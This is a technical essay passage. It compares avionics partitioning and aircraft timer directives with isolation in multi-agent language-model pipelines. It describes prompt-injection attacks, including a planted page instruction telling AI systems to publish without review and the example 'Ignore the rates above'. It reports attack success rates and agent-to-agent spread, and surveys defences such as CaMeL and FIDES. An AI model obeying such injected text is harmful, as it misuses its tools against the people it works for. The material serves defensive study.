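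In this guidance, both authorities reserve the term "IMA platform" for a multicore platform that provides robust partitioning. They also let the developer of such a platform leave the hosted applications out of the initial software list. The developer can therefore still plan the platform before anyone has written the applications, as DO-297 intends.

Robust partitioning in this sense is weaker than Rushby's Alternative Gold Standard, which forbids any effect on another partition's performance. The authorities require that a partition never use more than its allocated time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. VanderLeest and Wright (2022) made the same distinction in the title of an article for Rapita Systems, *Robust partitioning for multicore systems doesn't mean freedom from interference*. If the integrator gave D 18 ms and no combination of applications could make it need more,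 the time partitioning would be robust, even though D sometimes finished in 12 ms and sometimes in 18. D's core would waste the remaining 6 ms whenever the other cores were quiet.

Britain's aviation regulator (UK CAA, 2020) suggested adding a note to the European draft to warn less experienced applicants about later changes. After any modification, they would have to show that robust partitioning still held or run the full-system tests they had skipped the first time. The final texts omit the note, but the point follows from the guidance. A company that lost robust partitioning through a late change would have to run tests it had not planned for.

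### Testing against a substitute

*Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) proposed a way to keep separate acceptance on multicore platforms. The method is organised around DO-297's six tasks and relies on robust partitioning that engineers verify with interference generators. VanderLeest's earlier work with Thompson explains how the generators make this possible.

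In the first stage, engineers test the platform without any applications. They run one load generator alone to get a baseline, then run it alongside others that use the same resource from other cores. If the operating system is supposed to divide up the shared cache and the generators still slow one another, the partitioning has failed. If they don't slow one another, real applications should not interfere through the cache, because they use it less intensively. This stage fits Task 1 because the platform developer needs no information about the applications.

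In the second stage, engineers measure which resources an application uses and run it against generators for those resources. D's supplier would test D against the generators instead of against A, B and C. Because a generator is meant to cause at least as much interference as any real application could, the longest time measured should be an upper limit for D, whichever applications run alongside it. The supplier can complete this testing in Task 2, and the result remains valid if the integrator later replaces A.

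The argument has the same form as the assume-guarantee reasoning about the engine and its reverser, except that D's supplier assumes almost nothing about the other applications. VanderLeest and Thompson acknowledge its weak points. A generator exercises only channels that someone has thought of, usually one at a time, and the test must also take D through its own worst case. The resulting limit may also be so high that the processor's extra speed is of little use.

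Some other ways of reducing interference make the applications depend on each other again. Khelassi and colleagues propose a matrix that records how much the tasks in each pair slow each other down, so that the operating system can keep the worst pairs from running at the same time. When D joins A, B and C, an integrator has to measure three new pairs and perhaps change the schedule. This is feasible, but the evidence for one application then depends on which others are present.

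Companies have nevertheless obtained approvals. In September 2024 Collins Aerospace announced the first FAA equipment authorisation for a processor with all its cores in use, according to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024). Collins says the processor, which is in a cockpit display, can run software of every level on all its cores at once and has 75% more capability than a traditional single-core processor.

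### The Boeing 787 after 51 days

Evidence from aircraft in service comes mainly from airworthiness directives. The best-documented cases concern the platform rather than interference between applications.

Applications on the 787's shared platform, the common core system, exchange data over a common network. This network carries all flight-critical data, including airspeed, altitude, attitude (the aircraft's angle relative to the horizon) and engine operation. A monitoring function checks the age of messages so that the system does not use old data as if it were new. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), an aircraft could lose this function after 51 days of continuous power.

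The loss might do no harm by itself, and the crew might not know about it. But if one of the network's switches then failed, the displays could show old values as if they were valid. The FAA described several outcomes as potentially catastrophic. Both pilots might see the wrong attitude or altitude. They might also see a wrong airspeed with no indication of a fault, and get no warning of a stall or excessive speed.

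The FAA ordered operators to switch the aircraft's electrical power off and on at intervals set out in a Boeing service bulletin. It estimated that each power cycle would take an hour's work and cost $85 per aircraft, and that the rule would affect 196 aircraft on the US register. The agency considered the risk serious enough to adopt the rule without first asking for comments, and called it an interim measure.

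No application had overwritten another's memory or used another's time, but the applications depended on a common service to reject old data, and that service could stop without anyone noticing. In a federated aircraft, each receiving computer might have checked for old data itself. Those checks could also have had faults, but one defect would have been less likely to disable them all.

### Airbus aircraft after 149 hours

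The A350 had a similar problem, which airlines had already experienced. Some avionics systems lost communication with the aircraft's network. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, just over six days, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017). The affected equipment included the shared computing modules and the common remote data concentrators, which connect devices around the aircraft to the network. Some operators reported only a loss of redundancy, while others reported the complete loss of a function hosted on this equipment.

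EASA ordered operators to switch the power off and on again on the ground within 30 days, and to repeat this at least every 149 hours. It filed the order under the heading "Internal Timer" but did not state the cause. The 149-hour limit is almost exactly 2²⁹ milliseconds, which would fit a counter that had reached its largest value.

Airbus later corrected the software in both the modules and the concentrators. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018), which took effect in July 2019, let operators stop the resets once they had installed the new versions.

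The same limit of 149 hours applied to the A380. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0209R1* (2019) warned that several processing modules could partly or completely lose their ability to send messages. The remedy was again a reset, and later new software for the modules. EASA said the original events occurred on "an Airbus aeroplane" and found by analysis that the A380 was vulnerable too. The identical limit suggests that the two types shared part of their design. If so, the case illustrates a risk of reuse, because an accepted component can bring an undiscovered defect into the next aircraft along with its certification evidence.

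Spare modules give little protection against this kind of fault. A copy of a function on another processor helps only if the two fail at different times, and modules that start together with the same timer defect reach 149 hours together. EASA lists such shared design errors among its concerns. The faulty A350 circuit boards of 2025 made individual modules more likely to fail, but did not make them fail at the same time.

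The usage domain is supposed to be exhaustive, but each of these orders in effect added a condition that nobody had listed, that the power be switched off before a certain number of hours or days had passed. An application that followed every rule in the manual could still have lost its network connection. A test shorter than 149 hours would not have revealed the problem, however thoroughly it checked the partitions.

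### The Falcon 7X

The Dassault Falcon 7X, a business jet, is a less clear case. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2023-0003R1* (2024) describes a weak point in the architecture of the jet's avionics, which Dassault calls EASy. If a general-purpose input and output card also failed, the pilots' displays could show misleading data. EASA called the card failure "theoretical", so engineers had found the hazard by analysis.

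EASA first ordered changes to the flight manual and crew training in 2021. It later required an avionics upgrade and stopped allowing takeoff with Modular Avionic Unit 1B inoperative. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2025), published on 28 November 2025 and effective from 2 January 2026, made the upgrade compulsory in the United States. The FAA described the modifications as software upgrades that fix the weak point.

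The general-purpose card and the modular unit suggest shared hardware. But the authorities do not explain which functions share the card or how its failure affects the displays, and EASA filed the order under navigation, not integrated modular avionics. The case can reasonably be counted as a weakness in a common architecture, but it does not demonstrate that partitioning failed.

### Why the directives do not give a failure rate

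The 787 and Airbus orders show that a defect in a common platform can reach many functions, including those whose own software is sound. None of them describes an application that broke out of its partition, but this doesn't mean it never happens. Authorities issue directives when someone has discovered an unsafe condition, so a breach that had no visible effect, or that an airline attributed to another cause, would not appear. The directives also don't record how many hours the platforms ran or how often a partition contained a faulty program, and without those figures nobody can calculate how often partitioning fails.

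They also don't show whether shared computers are less safe than separate ones, because identical copies of a dedicated computer can fail together just as shared modules can. The 787 had another fault of the same kind in its generator control units, which regulate the electrical generators and are not part of the shared platform. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), these units could cause an aircraft powered continuously for 248 days to lose all its alternating-current power. The FAA again first ordered operators to switch the power off periodically and later required new software.

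## What do language models in a pipeline share, and what separates them?

In an invented example, a company uses a pipeline of three language models to produce and publish a weekly comparison of hotel prices. The reader opens hotels' web pages and notes the prices. The coder writes and runs a program to average the prices in each city. The reviewer checks the resulting table against the reader's notes, then either publishes it on the company's website or sends it back. All three are the same model from one provider and differ only in their instructions. They share a memory store, which keeps notes from week to week, and a set of credentials, which lets any of them fetch web pages, run programs and publish.

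An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the three models in turn. It assembles each model's context and carries out its tool calls. The coder and the reviewer have separate instructions, but both of their contexts contain the reader's notes and the same relevant entries from the memory store. The reviewer's context also contains the coder's program and table.

### The pipeline in avionics terms

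| Avionics | Example pipeline | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The provider's servers, the orchestrator, the memory store and the tools | The provider controls part of it and can change that part |
| Hosted application | The model with the reader's, coder's or reviewer's instructions | All three applications have the same weights |
| Partition | A separate context for each model | Text from the other models enters it |
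| Port | The route by which the orchestrator passes on notes, programs and tables | It carries free text, not values in a fixed format |
| Integrator | The company's engineers | They cannot inspect the provider's part of the platform |

The orchestrator is the closest match because it does some of a kernel's work. It controls which model runs next and where each message goes, and the models can't alter it as long as the coder's programs run on a different machine.

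The comparison is weaker for the hosted applications. An avionics supplier writes its own program, and the platform only runs it. In the language-model pipeline, the reader's instructions might be a page of English, and most of its behaviour comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The provider owns the weights, and all three applications share them, as they would share a platform. If the provider replaces the model, it changes the reader, the coder and the reviewer at once.

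The engineers may not know which model is running. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. In one set of coding tests, safety filters redirected 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Those tests simulated attacks, so ordinary coding work would presumably trigger the filters less often.

### Why a context has no partitions

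A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from everything in its context, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. Any token in the context can affect the result. An aircraft computer's MMU keeps applications' memory apart, but a language model has no comparable mechanism for separating tokens that are instructions from tokens that are only data. The orchestrator can put a label in front of the reader's notes, but the model processes that label as more text in its context.

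*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. An attacker can sometimes type a database command into a web form and have the database execute it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'", so a complete fix of this kind may never exist.

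*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar problem in the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A caller could operate the switch by whistling until engineers moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s.

The same separation is harder for the hotel pipeline, because some of the instructions in its data are useful. If one hotel's page has the sentence "Ignore the rates above, which are last year's," the reader should act on it. The reader should not act on a sentence in another page telling AI systems to publish the table without review. Both sentences are instructions from strangers and arrive by the same route, so the reader can distinguish them only by their meaning.

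Under Rushby's Alternative Gold Standard, one application may affect another only in the ways intended. On an aircraft, B can send C a wrong airspeed, but C's program will still treat it as an airspeed. In the pipeline, the company intends the reader's notes to influence the reviewer's opinion of the prices, but nothing stops them from also changing how strictly the reviewer checks the coder's program, or whether it checks the program at all. Two components that write to one context therefore fail the standard even when nothing is defective, because a model working as designed takes all the text into account.

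Separate contexts provide some isolation. The coder never receives the hotels' web pages, so the pages can affect it only through the reader's output or the memory store. This isolation is only partial because the models in a pipeline have to exchange text.

Developers also train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test of how well this works, using 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The researchers add an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part of the text. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction in the first case and not in the second. The score measures how well a model separates instructions from data, whereas an MMU blocks every forbidden access unless the hardware or its tables are faulty.

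Injected text can also make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in agents, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one. Some of that drop may come from runs in which the model followed the injected instructions, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model.

### Memory, credentials and quotas

Ordinary software can control which models can write to the memory store. For example, the orchestrator could let the reader add prices but not change the coder's notes. This would stop the reader from overwriting the notes, but whatever it writes would still end up in another model's context. The models use the store to read each other's entries, whereas aircraft applications that share scratch memory ignore what the others left there. The store also outlasts each run, so a bad note from one week can affect the next week's table.

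The website receives the same credentials whichever model tries to publish, so it can't block the reader while allowing the reviewer. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone without its privileges can trick it into misusing them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow. In the example, anyone who can edit a hotel's web page might be able to publish on the company's website, even though the reader never needs to publish anything.

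Quotas are much easier to divide. Suppose the company's account allows a million tokens a minute, and the reader uses 950,000 following a loop of pages that link to one another. If the coder needs 100,000 tokens in that minute, it has to wait. The orchestrator can prevent this by limiting the reader to 600,000 tokens a minute and the other two to 200,000 each.

A context also has a maximum length. If the coder's context holds 200,000 tokens and the reader's notes take up 195,000, the orchestrator may have to shorten something else, perhaps the coder's own instructions. Limiting the length of the notes prevents this. Such a limit works much like the fixed windows on an aircraft computer, because the orchestrator can enforce it by counting tokens, without interpreting the text.

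### Other customers on the same server

The pipeline also shares the provider's servers with other customers. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on demand. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that batch size can change a model's output even at a temperature of 0, where the output should be repeatable because the model always picks the most probable token.

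The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total:

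**(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0**

**0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1**

The server's software groups additions differently for different batch sizes, which causes tiny differences in the results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, these differences can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that changed text.

This violates the Alternative Gold Standard, even though no text leaks from one customer's request to another's. If the reviewer is evenly balanced between approving a table and rejecting it, the outcome could depend on how busy the server is. Server load can change the result here, whereas on a multicore aircraft processor the load from other applications mainly changes how long a program takes.

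Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations to add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. To measure the slowdown, the lab had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produce 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one graphics processor. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is about 60% longer than standard. The lab had put little effort into speed, so further work could probably reduce the slowdown. But a company that rents its model from a provider depends on the provider to install the fix.

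*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found that batch size can make a model's answers worse. The Feynman experiment does not show this, because both answers about his birthplace are correct. In the paper, the effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early step can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. The number and version of the graphics processors also changed the output. Evidence about a model therefore depends partly on the hardware that ran it, as does evidence about avionics software.

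### The same weights make the same mistakes

The company relies on the reviewer to catch the coder's mistakes, but both run on the same weights, so they can fail together, like the Airbus modules with the 149-hour limit. If the model tends to misread a certain date format, the coder may misread it and the reviewer may make the same mistake.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this tendency with agents that answered forecasting questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. A standard formula converts the correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that n agents are worth:

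**independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

For ten agents this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

The company could buy its reviewer from a different provider, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so two excellent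 models may be less diverse than two mediocre ones.

Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks:

- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. Unlike Kim and colleagues, this study found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.
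- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of different models had a correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, although the paper gives 1.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

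These tests used questions with known answers or outcomes, and a reviewer that can rerun the coder's program has evidence that a model answering from memory lacks. But Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge often accepted a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. The reviewer could likewise accept errors in the coder's table that it would have made itself.

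Mixing models still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models made the software more reliable, but the gain was less than half what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The paper concludes that a different vendor's name is weak evidence of independence, and that engineers should measure the correlation between models' errors and measure it again whenever a model changes.

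### How often injected text takes effect

Prompt injection is the most studied way for one part of a pipeline to disturb another. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described its indirect form, in which the injected text arrives through a web page, email or file. In 2024, the AgentDojo benchmark tested it on agents that call tools.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of attempts, which comes from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and not mention it in its reply to the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by agents that operated a computer screen, at 3.1%, and coding agents, at 2.5%.

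Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt, but they can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, resisted 99.5% of attempts but failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, failed at least once in all 37.

Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models tested, depending on the model. A company that uses a different model for each step therefore can't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the rest.

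Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, built a benchmark from attacks like these. Anthropic published results for 1,804 of them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,810. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The table combines these results with those of the competition.

| Test | Model | Success rate |
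|---|---|---|
| Competition, each attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Competition, each attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Benchmark, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
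| Automated attacker, each attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% |
| Automated attacker, each attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | 2.1% |

Newer models resist known attacks much better, as the two OpenAI models show. The companies ran the benchmark with different safeguards, so a small gap between their models means little. The automated attacker was far more successful against Fable 5.1 than the fixed attacks were, succeeding at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. It had trained on those same scenarios, an advantage real attackers would lack.

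These are also the tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered most of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.3% therefore measures a model, a filter and a substitute together. An integrator who looked only at Fable 5.1's own answers would have expected almost no successes.

An attack's success also depends on where the text enters. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through a group chat succeeded against every model tested, while attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. *LivePI* attributes the group-chat result at least partly to how the agent software handles chat messages. In avionics terms, that is a weakness of the platform. *INFUSE*, which covered a wider range of models, many of them older, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded by one method of judging and 15.4% by another.

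None of these figures is a failure rate for the hotel pipeline. A hardware failure rate describes chance events, but an attacker can choose the weakest route and repeat whatever works.

### Spread from one agent to another

If injected text takes effect in the reader, it can reach the coder and the reviewer through the notes or the memory store. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces research on this kind of spread to two studies from 2024. Lee and Tiwari showed that an agent could copy a malicious prompt and pass it to other agents, and Gu and colleagues used images to spread an attack between agents.

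*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an infection spread among groups of 30 agents that exchanged files and kept memories. Each run began with three infected files. An agent infected early passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, enough for it to grow. However, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. With GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nearly every agent became infected, while with GPT-5.6 Luna some escaped in every run. The agents whose files were read by the most others spread the infection most. In the hotel pipeline, both other models read the reader's notes.

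Agents can resist the spread of an idea. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), the most susceptible agents had no task and no defined role, and an explicit warning in an agent's role description made it completely immune. Some agents that had not adopted the idea persuaded others to drop it. The reader, coder and reviewer all have tasks and roles, which should help, though the experiment does not show that a warning would stop an attacker who had prepared for it.

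*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) reports the result most relevant to separate acceptance. GPT-5.1 got a perfect score of 100 when tested directly for resistance to malicious prompts. But in a team of robots with one compromised member, where the messages came from other robots, it scored 0.62 for infectiousness, a measure of how far it passed the malicious influence on, and 0.77 for obedience to that influence. A supplier that had tested the model only against outsiders would have had accurate results that didn't cover messages from other robots in the team.

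OpenAI tested two of its models with a message board full of improper instructions that appeared to come from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI notes that its measurements don't cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same software, which is how the hotel pipeline works.

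## Can strong isolation be built around language models?

A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data in its own context, so a firm boundary has to come from ordinary software outside the model. Aircraft partitioning works on the same principle, since the kernel ends an application's turn whether or not the application yields. A language model only produces text. Nothing changes on a website or in a mailbox until another program carries out a tool call in that text, and that program can check the call first and refuse it.

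In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Designers who follow this rule assume that an attacker may completely fool the model that reads the text, so they limit what that model can do.

### A separate model for each application

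*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to assistants that run apps from outside developers. These assistants usually load all their apps' descriptions into one context. In one demonstration, a malicious taxi app's description made the model add $10 to a competitor's fares. Apps can also interfere by accident. A fiction-writing app included an instruction to be imaginative, and the model then mixed a story into another app's diagnosis of a patient's symptoms.

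IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, memory and instance of a language model. A central hub, which the researchers compare to an operating system's kernel, connects the apps:

1. The hub chooses an app for the user's request and, with the user's permission, gives it the data it needs.
2. The app's model works on the request in its own context.
3. If the app needs help from another app, it asks the hub, which supplies a format for the request and the reply.
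4. Ordinary software checks each message against the format, and the user approves the exchange.

The design guarantees that one app can affect another only through messages that the hub carries and the user permits. The user has to trust the hub, the model and the company that hosts them. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks within a single app, so a malicious email can still take over the email app.

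The researchers ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, always with a warning attached. Those attacks would succeed only if the user approved the request, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

Isolation did not reduce the number of correct answers, but it slowed requests. The average time per request rose from 32 to 39 seconds with one app, and from 58 to 127 seconds with 10 to 13 apps. In a sample of requests, the cost was 1.85 times as high.

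IsolateGPT resembles the ideal system in Rushby's Gold Standard, in which every application has its own computer and messages travel only on permitted lines. It does not meet the Alternative Gold Standard whenever applications exchange free text, because an approved message still enters another model's context. Messages limited to a date or a number carry much less risk.

### A planner that never reads the data

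CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, CaMeL has three main parts:

- The planner is a model that receives the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out every step.
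- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an email address. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It stores the extracted values where the planner can't see them, and records where each value came from and who may read it.

These records matter because an attacker might leave the plan alone but change the data in it, for example by replacing an email address. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that can reject an address from an untrusted source.

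The guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that untrusted data can't add a step to the program, although it can affect which existing branch runs. Users have to trust the planner, the interpreter, the tool descriptions and the policies.

The interpreter has a known gap, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a web page mentions a discount. If the page doesn't mention one, the variable stays at "no", and the interpreter may label it as trusted even though its value depended on the page. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 analysis of the design for businesses, says that features CaMeL inherits from Python make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

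CaMeL comes close to meeting the Alternative Gold Standard for its planner. The planner writes its program before any untrusted data arrives, so the data cannot change the program. The quarantined model does not have this protection, and an attacker can control everything it returns.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs, much as an integrator checks a schedule before the first flight. A company could require this of the invented hotel pipeline:

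**on every path through the program, no publishing until the review is complete**

CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every possible path between them. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, it returns that path to the planner to correct. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who is allowed to read a document, still need a check while the program runs.

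### Agents that are secure separately but not together

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it doesn't hold when several CaMeL agents work together.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The coordinator gets the applications from a database agent, summarises them and asks a messaging agent to send the summary. One database record contains an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents write the same programs whether or not that record is present. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and sends the details to the outsider.

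Every agent has kept its own guarantee, but the messaging agent's guarantee assumes that its instructions come from a trusted source, and the coordinator's guarantee doesn't cover that. The researchers also proved that this weakness is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests only from the one above it. If there are at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data affect an agent's plan. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to pass the result of one tool call on to another.

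The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and variables, which the planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The coordinator can therefore write "send the attached summary" but can't put the summary in the instruction itself.

The researchers tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents moved from one agent's data into another's instructions.

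The design covers only trees of agents. The researchers leave systems with shared memory, like the hotel pipeline, for future work. Each memory entry would have to keep the record of its source. Otherwise, a note that the reader copied from a web page one week could reach a planner as a trusted instruction the next.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance. FIDES, a design from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the planner choose one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

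**readers of the result = people who may read both sources**

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

A policy then checks each tool call against the labels. It can block an important action if untrusted text influenced the choice to take it, or a message if any recipient isn't allowed to read its contents. An ordinary agent under these rules would become almost useless after reading one email from a stranger, because everything in its context would then count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in variables that the planner can pass on without reading.

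Sometimes the planner needs to know something about a variable's contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A quarantined model can read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the planner see the answer.

FIDES guarantees that confidential data won't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but an observer might still infer something about the data from the order or timing of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference, the property on which Di Vito based his model of partitioning. They judged it too restrictive because it would forbid almost any action visible to outsiders once the agent had read a secret.

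FIDES therefore doesn't meet the Alternative Gold Standard. It is closer to what Rushby's slides called safe protection, because untrusted data can change what the planner does but can't make it take an action the policy forbids. That protection holds only if the labels and policies are right. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The totals below are their results weighted by the number of tasks in each area.

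| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | About 79 of 97 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | About 40 of 97 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | About 50 of 97 |

The policy checks alone stopped the attacks, and without them FIDES still allowed 21 attacks. The variables recovered some of the lost tasks. The tested version didn't restrict the quarantined model to fixed answers, because most tasks didn't need that restriction.

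On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced the release of FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

### Patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six patterns for agents with limited jobs. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What can still go wrong |
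|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It picks the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | Injected text changes the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document is false |
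| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only as named variables | The variables contain false values |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance | The program processes false data |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Injected text remains in the other data |

The action selector gives the strongest isolation. Results never return to the model, so they can't change its behaviour. For those results, the pattern satisfies the Alternative Gold Standard. But such a model can't read a hotel's web page and report the price. The other patterns let untrusted text influence some part of the result, and a designer has to decide which part can safely be wrong.

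### The hotel reader behind a boundary

The hotel pipeline could combine map-reduce with a program written in advance. The coder doesn't need to see any web pages to write that program, so it can act as the planner:

1. The program fetches each page on the company's fixed list of hotels.
2. It gives each page to a separate instance of the reader, which has no tools and can return only a price in euros.
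3. It averages the prices for each city.
4. It passes the table to the reviewer, which can answer only yes or no.
5. If the answer is yes, it publishes the table on the company's website.

Suppose a city has three hotels that charge €120, €140 and €160, an average of €140. The third hotel hides instructions on its page for AI systems to publish the table without review and to record its price as €70.

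The reader can't publish anything because it has no tools. It can't pass the instruction on to the reviewer because the program accepts only a number. The page can't change the other hotels' prices because a different instance reads each page. These protections hold even if the reader is completely misled by the page.

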